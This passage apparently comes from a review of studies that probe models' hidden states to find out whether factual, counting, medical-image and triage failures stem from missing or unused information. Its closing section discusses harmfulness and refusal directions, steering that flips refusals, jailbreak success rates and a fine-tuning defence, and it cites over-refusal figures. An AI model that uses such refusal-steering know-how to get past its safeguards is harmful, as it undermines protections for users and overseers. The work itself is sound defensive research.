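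One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers.

In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The more different wrong answers there were, the less likely this was to happen by luck. With only four, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single correct answer first one time in five. Questions about spouses and authors probably produced many more wrong names, which would make luck a poor explanation.

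The probe's training doesn't easily explain the result either. Its correct examples were the model's own top answers, and its wrong examples came from more random sampling. If anything, this should have trained the probe to score probable answers above ones the model never gives.

But the probe reads a state that exists only after someone has supplied the answer. Its result shows that the model can recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct, as the multiple-choice results do for closed models. It doesn't show that the information was in the hidden state when the model was about to answer "BMW".

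Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the probe was useful, but didn't intervene on the hidden states. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's top-scoring answer would have been right 32.0% of the time.

### Answers that are readable before the model speaks

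In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined models' internal state just before the answer, when the text does not yet contain it. They asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each. When a model failed to rank the first token of the right answer highest, they checked whether that token had been readable in the middle and later layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than the decoys, which were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

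They read the states in three ways: by applying the model's own output head early (the *logit lens*), by doing the same after correcting for differences between layers, and by using a trained probe. The table gives the range across the eight models.

| Way of reading the state | Failures in which the right token was readable |
|---|---|
| Output head applied early | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Output head with correction | 33.3% to 42.5% |
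| Trained probe | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| Same probe trained on randomised labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |
| All three readings agree (excluding the randomised control) | 9.8% to 16.0% |

The randomised control picked the right token from among eight decoys about as often as guessing would, which is 11% of the time. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points, so some failures contain a readable trace of the answer. In most failures, though, the probe found no trace. Picking the right token from among eight decoys is also much easier than picking it from a whole vocabulary.

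Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state so that it pointed towards the right token as strongly as in a typical success. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random edit of the same size. The researchers had to know the answer to make the edit, so its success doesn't show that these were readout failures. The edit also worked when the right token hadn't been readable. Among failures with similar logit margins, the readable ones recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often than the unreadable ones.

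Even when the first token was right, the rest of the answer was often wrong. After the edit, the models gave a correct full answer in only 31% to 38% of the failures.

In a patching experiment, Ruscio and Thompson used questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format but not with another. They copied the last position's state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This made the right token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The copied state must therefore have carried something specific to the fact, not just the right answer format. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 18 to 45 pairs per model.

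The last quarter of the network could evidently produce the right token when it received a better state. So these failures began before the output head, because the information reaching the last position was too weak or missing.

### Counting words

In the list-counting study by Ait Hou and colleagues, probes recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the wrong answers, but the seven models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 32B got every list of 10 common words right but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it usually answered 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. OLMo 2 32B often gave the same few mid-sized numbers, and 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low.

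All seven models scored 7 to 24 points higher on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the strings take far more tokens per item. If the models had failed because they split words into confusing tokens, the strings should have been harder. The strings are also more distinctive, which may have helped.

Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct the odd-number errors by multiplying the output of a late feed-forward block by −0.5. This fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen it also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84. An edit that let the model use the true count should correct the odd lists without damaging the even ones. This edit probably just changed which of two neighbouring numbers the model was more likely to output, so it doesn't support the probe's result.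 Garcia's retraining of the digit rows is better evidence of a readout fault in counting, because it left the hidden states unchanged.

Asking for a numbered list before the total eliminated almost all the errors in the three models tested: Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B. The models can therefore count these lists when they do it in writing.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five small models on counting how often a word appears in a list such as "apple apple apple". With ten apples, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe predicted the true count with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onward.

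The probe was trained on only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and the prompts were otherwise identical. As in the list-counting study, the probe could therefore have relied on prompt length rather than the count, which would explain near-perfect decoding after a single layer.

Venkatesh concludes that a late feed-forward block overwrites the correct count with a wrong one. The evidence comes from applying the output head just before and just after this block. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top-ranked number changed from the correct 10 to 14. But it changed from 12 to 8 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 7 to 8 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so in those two models the block replaced one wrong number with another. Disabling the block changed the wrong answer, which confirms that the block affects the output, but this would show that the block was hiding the right answer only if the right answer returned.

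### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about questions such as how many times "i" appears in "distribution". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

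Probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they hadn't seen in training. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions. The probes may also have done part of the counting themselves, by adding up the letters in each piece of the word.

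Datta and colleagues say that the last layers suppress the correct answer. Their measure is

Δp = P(the answer the model gives) − P(the correct answer),

which they calculated at successive layers by applying the output head early. On the errors, this gap grew in the last layers, and they take the growth as a sign of suppression. But the gap has to end up positive whenever the model is wrong. Suppose the probabilities of the wrong and right answers rise from 1% each to 60% and 30%. Δp grows from 0 to 30 points, although the right answer has become far more likely. To show suppression, you would need to see the right answer's own probability or score fall.

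Activation patching weakly supported the claim. Copying the output of one last-layer attention head from a prompt with the right answer reduced Qwen2.5 3B's preference for that answer by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. Datta and colleagues didn't test whether disabling the supposedly suppressive parts corrects the answers.

### Causes that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models were Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On 80 such questions, the models were right 35% to 53% of the time. Linear probes on the same models were right at least 96.9% of the time, although trained only on questions that agree with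 common sense.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probes' labels were partly tied to the format of the question. Each question had a partner with cause and effect swapped, so a probe might succeed by detecting which one the question names first. They therefore built a stricter set with six types of question. On Qwen2.5 14B, the probe got all of these right, but so did the model. The cleanest evidence that the model encodes causal direction therefore comes from questions where there is no failure to explain.

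Three interventions on Qwen2.5 7B gave mixed results:

- Erasing the causal direction from the hidden state removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs on a question and its swapped partner. A comparison direction fitted to nonsense stories removed 32%, and a random one removed nothing. The model does use this direction, but the test covered 30 pairs that agree with common sense, and not the errors.
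- Pushing the state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.
- Copying the whole state at layer 27 from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of the 42 wrong answers (57%).

The last result is weaker than it looks, because copying the state at layer 27 may only transfer the other question's yes or no. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so the state at that point already largely determines the answer. A donor that was right half the time would correct about 21 of the 42 errors, and the observed 24 isn't clearly better.

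Changing the form of the answer had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.3% when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows, one for each direction. The model had clearly extracted at least the causal direction described in the prompt. But the two questions aren't equivalent, because choosing an arrow doesn't require deciding whether a causal link exists. A misplaced threshold between yes and no, like the one in the logic study, could also account for part of the gap.

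### Values the model has to keep in mind

In the cases so far, the model may never have worked out the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the prompt states the answer. The prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and, after some filler text, another word to KEY2. After more filler, the model has to give the value of KEY1.

With filler sections of 256 tokens, Qwen2.5 3B answered 20% of these questions correctly, and with 512 tokens it answered none. Karim and colleagues trained a probe on the errors in which the model had chosen a wrong word from about 50 candidates. The probe's input was the final-layer state at the last position, which the output head also uses. The probe identified the right word in 74% of these errors at 256 tokens and 39% at 512. Random guessing among the candidates would be right 2% of the time.

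Prompt length can't explain this success, because it doesn't indicate which word belongs to KEY1. But the 2% baseline is too low. If the state only registers which two words the prompt assigned, a probe that picks one of them at random will be right half the time. The result at 256 tokens is still good evidence of unused information when compared with a 50% baseline. At 512 tokens, the probe failed on most of the errors, and many of them may be routing failures.

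Karim and colleagues describe these failures with a ratio they call routing efficiency, which is the mutual information between the right word and the answer divided by the mutual information between the right word and the hidden state. The problem with mutual information described earlier makes this ratio low for almost any model that often answers wrongly.

In the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, patching late attention blocks from a successful run into a failing one tended to restore the right word, while patching late feed-forward blocks tended to damage it. This fits the idea that the model has the word but fails to use it, but the patched attention output may also have brought in a word that the failing run lacked at that position.

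Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens was the most effective remedy. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen2.5 3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This is a good practical fix, but it places the answer close to the question, so it should work whether the information was unused or missing.

In a transformer, the states at the original assignment remain available, and attention can return to them later. *Mamba* models work differently. They are recurrent, which means that they keep what they have read in a memory of fixed size and update it after every token:

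h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t.

Here h is the memory and x_t is the current token's representation. The model calculates a *selection gate* from x_t to control the balance between the two terms. When the gate's value is high, the model writes the new token strongly and erases much of the old memory, and when it is low, the model mostly keeps the old memory.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two such models, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and Codestral Mamba, by giving them a phone book and asking for one person's number. Limited memory is the usual explanation for Mamba's failures on such tasks. To check this, the researchers named the person before the phone book, so the model had to remember only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy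 on long phone books.

In a test where each entry contained one of 20 professions instead of a phone number, probes found less information about the right entry in the memory when it wasn't marked. An intervention by Yarden and colleagues supports this result. They copied the gate values for only the ten digits of the right number from the marked prompt into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the level of the unmarked one. Just increasing the gate values at those digits made accuracy nearly perfect.

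The models could retrieve the number once the gates wrote it to memory strongly enough, so the original fault was an encoding failure, even though the digits were in the input.

The gates failed because they responded too late. With the mark, a probe could identify the relevant entry within one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates needed several more to reflect it. By then, the digits had passed through many of the layers where copying the gate values helped most. A larger memory wouldn't fix that, because each layer has to select what to write before the information about what matters reaches it.

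## Failures in medical text and images

A developer whose medical model misses emergencies can replace the image encoder, train the model further or add a separate classifier to check its output. The right choice depends on whether the model's hidden states encode the warning signs. Several recent studies conclude that they often do, because probes on the hidden states are more accurate than the models' answers, but part of that difference comes from how the researchers measured it.

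### Triage messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice when a patient's message calls for action. Of their 400 cases, 144 contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction, a dangerous combination of drugs or a risk of suicide. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three doctors labelled every case.

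The models replied in free text, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases (16%). A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, and they tried to close it in four ways:

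- A second model, Steerling-8B, routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and a user can set the strength of each one. For each type of hazard, the researchers set the 20 most relevant concepts to fixed values.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many separate features. It found 3,695 features that went along with hazards. They set the top 20 to the average strength they had in detected hazards, or to twice that.
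- They took the difference between Qwen's average hidden states for detected and missed hazards at layer 22, and added it to the state at the last position. They call this activation patching, although it doesn't copy a state from another run.
- They did much the same at layer 23 with what they call a truthfulness separator vector.

The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the doctor-written cases.

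| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, hazard features strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
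| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

Setting Steerling's hazard concepts to zero corrected some missed hazards, although it should have made the model less likely to report one. Switching off random concepts corrected more, so both edits probably just disturbed the model. Steerling is also a poor model for studying unused knowledge. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it barely distinguished them, and the researchers trained their probes only on Qwen.

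The autoencoder experiment changed no outcomes, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But as they describe it, the edit also replaced each hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which should have changed at least a few replies. A programming error could explain the result equally well. Scrambling the hidden states at the same point would show whether edits there affect the output.

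The layer 23 direction did best, correcting 24% of the missed hazards and losing 6% of the correct detections. The researchers ran out of computing time for a random control at strength 10, but the results at strength 5 suggest that the direction matters. They don't say how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. Steering that made Qwen more likely to recommend urgent care for everyone would also correct many misses and lose few detections, much like moving the threshold in the logic study.

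### What the 53-point gap measures

The 53-point gap is the probe's AUC of 98.2% minus the model's sensitivity of 45.1%. The two measures aren't on the same scale. A model that flags every message has a sensitivity of 100% and an AUC of 50%. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. Qwen's replies were right in 281 of the 400 cases (70%) and the probe was right in 96%, a gap of 26 points.

The keyword search also missed many replies that flagged a hazard. Qwen was prompted to advise a care coordinator, so it often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the search didn't match. With a better search, sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 supposed misses were hazards that Qwen had flagged.

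Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the steering results because they scored steered and unsteered replies in the same way, but it could if steering changes the model's phrasing. The directions came from comparing hazards the search counted as detected with those it counted as missed, so they may partly capture the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider". A steered reply that switched from the second phrase to the first would count as a correction.

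The probe has a problem of its own. Hazards make up 132 of the 200 doctor-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages, so a probe could do well by recognising who wrote the text. Suppose it gave every doctor-written case the same high score and every real message the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be

(132/144)(188/256) + ½[(132/144)(68/256) + (12/144)(188/256)] = 0.673 + 0.152 ≈ 0.83.

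Basu and colleagues report probe results for all 400 cases together but not for each source separately. The overall AUC still limits how much the source can explain, assuming that it pools the scores of all the cases. The probe wrongly ranked about 680 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. Only 132 × 68 = 8,976 of these pairs are entirely doctor-written. Even if all 680 mistakes were among those, the AUC for the doctor-written cases would be 0.92, so the probe must have used more than the source. For the real messages, which form only 2,256 pairs, the same calculation gives a minimum AUC of just 0.70.

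Vocabulary could explain much of the rest. The probe's AUC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, and its lowest value was 0.954, at layer 3. The probe used the hidden state averaged over the whole message, which in the earliest layers mostly reflects which words appear. Many hazards have telltale words, so a simple classifier based on word counts might do almost as well. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show that Qwen had recognised the danger.

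The failed steering doesn't show that the information was absent either, because the edit may have missed it. The layer 23 direction separates detected hazards from missed ones, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazards from harmless cases was only 0.50. The researchers also added it at the last position, while the probe averaged over every position in the message.

The failure also doesn't show that the readout was sound. The hazards ranged from overdoses to breaches of privacy, so a faulty readout might need a different correction for each kind. A better test would be to ask Qwen for a yes or no, then compare the AUC of its logit margin with the AUC of a probe at the same position.

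Developers should improve the scoring before trying to repair the model, since better scoring removes about half of the apparent misses. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review, which could work even if Qwen itself never uses the information. But the real messages contain only 12 hazards, far too few to show that the monitor would work in practice. An ordinary text classifier might do the same job without access to hidden states.

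### Collapsed lungs

When a model fails on images, it more plausibly lacks the information. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested models on seven chest X-ray findings, with 432 positive and 432 negative images for each. One finding was a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed all 432 collapsed lungs, often describing the signs fluently and then saying they were absent.

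These models can answer yes, since they correctly confirmed that the images were chest X-rays, and HuatuoGPT reported 64% of the cases of infiltration, another finding. Full-resolution images didn't help, and Qwen never detected a collapsed lung under any of four prompts. A version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters detected 19 of the 432 cases.

Kale and Bajwa compared the models' logit margins with linear probes on the last layer, at the position where the model answers. They reran the probes on a second set of images in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung.

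| Model | Collapsed lungs detected | AUC of the model's margin | AUC of the probe | Probe, positives without drains | Probe, radiologists' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

In both failing models, the margin ranked the first set of images slightly better than the probe did, so the probe detected no information that the output scores lacked. The probe could have matched the margin by copying the output head's weights, so 864 images were probably too few to train it well. The threshold is clearly wrong because these models always answer no, but moving it wouldn't help much. The best threshold, estimated with the bell-curve formula from the logic study, would raise accuracy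 from 50% to about 56% for Qwen and 60% for HuatuoGPT. Lingshu, which started from the same base model as HuatuoGPT, got 77% right.

Even this weak signal may not come from the lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and many of the positive images show one. When Kale and Bajwa kept only the positives without a visible drain, the probe's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu and below 0.5 for both failing models. These figures are imprecise, because only 92 positives had no drain and the drain labels came from a model. Removing the direction that encodes the drain changed the AUC by at most 0.067, but as with other erasure tests, the drain may still be readable along other directions.

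Kale and Bajwa give most weight to the second set of images, where the failing models' probes reached 0.716 and 0.746. The radiologists' outlines confirm that a lung is collapsed but don't rule out a visible drain, so drains could account for some of the probes' success. There are no margins for these images, so it isn't clear whether the output scores contain the same information.

The evidence that information gets lost inside the network is suggestive at best. In Qwen, the probe's AUC fell from 0.634 at layer 1, its best layer, to 0.545 at the last layer, while in the two working models the signal was strongest in the late layers. But when the researchers chose Qwen's layer without using the test images, the AUC was only 0.578, which is within the last layer's margin of error (0.507 to 0.583).

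The failing models therefore seem to have more than one fault. They represent a collapsed lung only weakly at the point where they produce their answer, some of the signal may be lost before that point, and the threshold keeps what remains from showing in the answer. A repair at the output is unlikely to be enough, although Kale and Bajwa suggest it might be. The probe's AUC in their results is 0.72 to 0.75, so even the best cut-off on its score would be right about two times in three on a balanced set of images.

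A developer using Qwen would probably do better with further training than with a classifier on its last layer. Medical training turned the same base model into Lingshu, a useful detector, but HuatuoGPT also had medical training and detected nothing, so the choice of training data and method matters a great deal. Probing the image encoder would help the developer decide whether to replace it. A strong signal there would point to a routing failure, which a new encoder wouldn't fix.

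### Does medical training add information?

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) compared probes with prompted answers across many more models. They used three sets of medical image questions, most of them yes-or-no, and trained each probe on up to 1,000 labelled examples. The gaps in accuracy were often large. For example, on questions about pathology slides, Gemma 4B answered 57.0% correctly when prompted, while a probe on its hidden states got 86.4%.

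They also retrained the probes for two models after replacing every image with a black rectangle. The other two question sets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, are mostly about scans and X-rays.

| Model and questions | Prompted answer | Probe | Probe with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
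| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% |

On VQA-RAD, a probe that never received the picture scored about as well as the models that received it. It must have learned which answers usually go with which questions. Adding the picture raised the probes' accuracy by 7 to 8 points on VQA-RAD and 15 to 16 on SLAKE, so the probes do use visual information, but their total accuracy greatly overstates how much.

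In this comparison, the probe also gets labelled examples that the prompted model doesn't. To correct for this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the full training data and then probed them using a subset of it. The gap disappeared on the pathology questions, but the probes still led on SLAKE (84.7% to 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% to 59.5%). The 59.5% is lower than most of the study's models scored without fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning may have gone badly. The pathology result is more useful to a developer because it shows that a large gap that looks like unused knowledge can disappear once the model itself is trained on the task.

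Medical training generally did little to improve the probes. In 14 comparisons between a general model and its medical version, the medical version's probe was better in eight and worse in six, with a median gain of about 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain, 11.3 points, came from a model trained on questions from the same three benchmarks. A developer therefore can't assume that a model sold as medical encodes more of the information a particular task needs.

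### Misleading text and missing evidence

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates two errors that models make on image questions. In one, a sentence in the prompt contradicts the picture, and the model follows the sentence. In the other, the researchers black out the part of the picture needed to answer the question, and the model still gives a definite answer, although the prompt allows "unknown".

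These errors closely match the two kinds of failure in this report. The model had answered all of the same questions correctly without the misleading sentences. When the picture comes before the text, a misleading sentence can't change the hidden states at the image positions, so the first error is a readout failure. The second is an encoding failure by design, because the picture doesn't contain the evidence and the best the model can do is decline to answer.

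Zhu and colleagues looked for attention heads whose removal reduced each error without much harm to performance on ordinary questions. As a comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Error and model | Measure | Before | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sentence before the question, Hulu-Med 4B | Follows the sentence | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
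| Misleading sentence before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B | Follows the sentence | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| Misleading sentence before the answer, InternVL3.5 4B | Follows the sentence | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
| Evidence blacked out, Hulu-Med 4B | Says "unknown" | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| Evidence blacked out, InternVL3.5 4B | Says "unknown" | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |

The first three rows use VQA-RAD and the last two use SLAKE. The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. The evidence that the two errors have separate mechanisms is weaker. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the two sets of heads don't overlap, but Hulu-Med has 1,152 heads, and random sets of 6 and 10 would share no head about 95% of the time. The two sets do lie at different depths, roughly layers 12 to 22 for misleading text and 31 to 35 for missing evidence. A more direct test would remove each set and measure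 the effect on the other error.

The repair for misleading text was tested only on questions where the model had read the picture correctly and the text was wrong. In a hospital, the notes are sometimes right when the model has misread the scan, and a model that relies less on text could then do worse.

Removing the heads linked to missing evidence lowered Hulu-Med's accuracy on clear pictures from 100% to 90.7% and raised correct abstentions on blacked-out ones by 27.3 points. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, removing the heads improves overall results only when more than about a quarter of pictures lack the evidence. Fine-tuning the model to say "unknown" raised correct abstentions by 16.7 points and lowered accuracy on clear pictures by 3.0, so it improves overall results when more than about 15% of pictures lack the evidence. Fine-tuning is therefore the better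 choice for a clinic whose images are mostly good. A new encoder can't help with evidence that isn't in the image, though a separate check on image quality could.

### Coordinates in the image encoder

It is hard to say exactly what a model should have encoded from a medical image. It is easier with a chart, because the researcher chooses every data point. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes and asked three models to count the points, locate them, measure distances and find averages and extremes.

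Linear probes recovered the points' coordinates from the image encoder with 100% accuracy in all three models, even for combinations of coordinates absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy was lower in the language model that receives the encoder's output. It dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, rose through the layers of Llama 3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. The 100% accuracy shows that the encoder hadn't lost the positions, which is what matters for locating this failure. It doesn't show that the encoder computed them, because a probe might also be able to read them from raw pixels.

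The models' behaviour suggests the same conclusion. When asked to list the coordinates, Llama was 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% accurate on the most crowded ones, while InternVL3 remained nearly perfect. Giving Llama and LLaVA the correct coordinates greatly improved their answers. Some of that gain is trivial, because the list already contains the answers to questions about where a point is.

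Poor transfer of information from the encoder to the language model can't explain every failure, though. All three models scored 0% at counting 16 points, including InternVL3, which could list points almost perfectly. Supplying the correct coordinates also made the models worse at answering questions about trends, clusters and outliers on plots with 16 to 128 points.

For charts like these, a developer would gain little from an encoder that locates points more accurately. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 examples, which raised accuracy by 18.5 to 23.5 percentage points, to between 77.7% and 85.9%. A separate tool that reads the coordinates and passes them to the language model could help with questions about a few points, but it would be the wrong fix for questions about overall patterns.

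### Sorting errors by behaviour

A developer can get some information about where an error arises before training any probes. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions that require a model to recognise something in a picture and then recall a fact about it, such as where an insect lives. When the model answered incorrectly, they first checked whether it recognised the insect. It had to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones, which random answers would achieve one time in 16. If it passed, they asked the question again with the insect's name in it. A correct answer then meant the model had stored the fact but hadn't recalled it from the picture.

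They then trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model answered, and used the predictions to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image, naming the object, rewording the question or supplying the fact. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of the gain could come from the help itself, since supplying a fact is useful whatever caused the error. Judging the diagnosis requires comparing how much the matching remedy helps with how much a mismatched one does. The probes only weakly predicted whether the model could recall a fact once it had the name.

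The same approach would suit the collapsed lungs. A developer could describe the signs in words, for example a thin line at the edge of the lung with no lung markings beyond it, and ask the model whether they indicate a pneumothorax. If the model answers yes to this description and no to descriptions of healthy lungs, it has the medical knowledge, and the developer should look for the fault in the image encoder or in how the visual information reaches the answer. If the model also fails on the written descriptions, a better encoder alone won't be enough.

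## Failures in safety behaviour

When a language model helps with a harmful request, its hidden states may not encode that the request is harmful (an encoding failure), or they may encode this without it leading to a refusal (a readout failure). For a readout failure, developers could try to make the encoded information trigger a refusal, or build a monitor that reads it.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

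Chat models wrap each request in a fixed template, whose last tokens mark where the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At each position they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked where the requests that the model handled wrongly fell relative to these clusters.

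When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request lay closer to the harmful cluster, but its state at the end of the template lay closer to those for requests it had properly answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the end of the template whether the model will refuse it.

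The average difference between the clusters gives a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them, so they are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can still encode the same information, so the interventions are better evidence on whether the two directions encode different things.

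Adding either direction to the states for a harmless request made the models refuse it. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The unchanged "No" is weak evidence, because a push towards refusal words would also produce it. Harmful requests, for which the right answer was "Certainly", are a better test. Adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No", the opposite of what a stronger signal of harm should do.

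A reader commenting on a forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly elicit refusal words. This interpretation still supports two separate directions, but it doesn't show that the model used the harmfulness direction when it wrongly answered a request.

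### A defence that couples them

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, fine-tuned models so that harmful requests would activate both directions. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the state at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the method minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

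where m is a target value. For a harmless request, it penalises positive values of either cosine. Similar terms apply while the model writes its reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack and the share of requests refused on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

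| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks succeed | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks succeed | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures and barely changed the models' general abilities. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless requests. That term could explain much of the difference in false refusals.

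The loss also doesn't make refusal depend on the harm signal, because it adds two separate penalties and training can raise each cosine independently. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers, but that could be because both now respond to the same labels.

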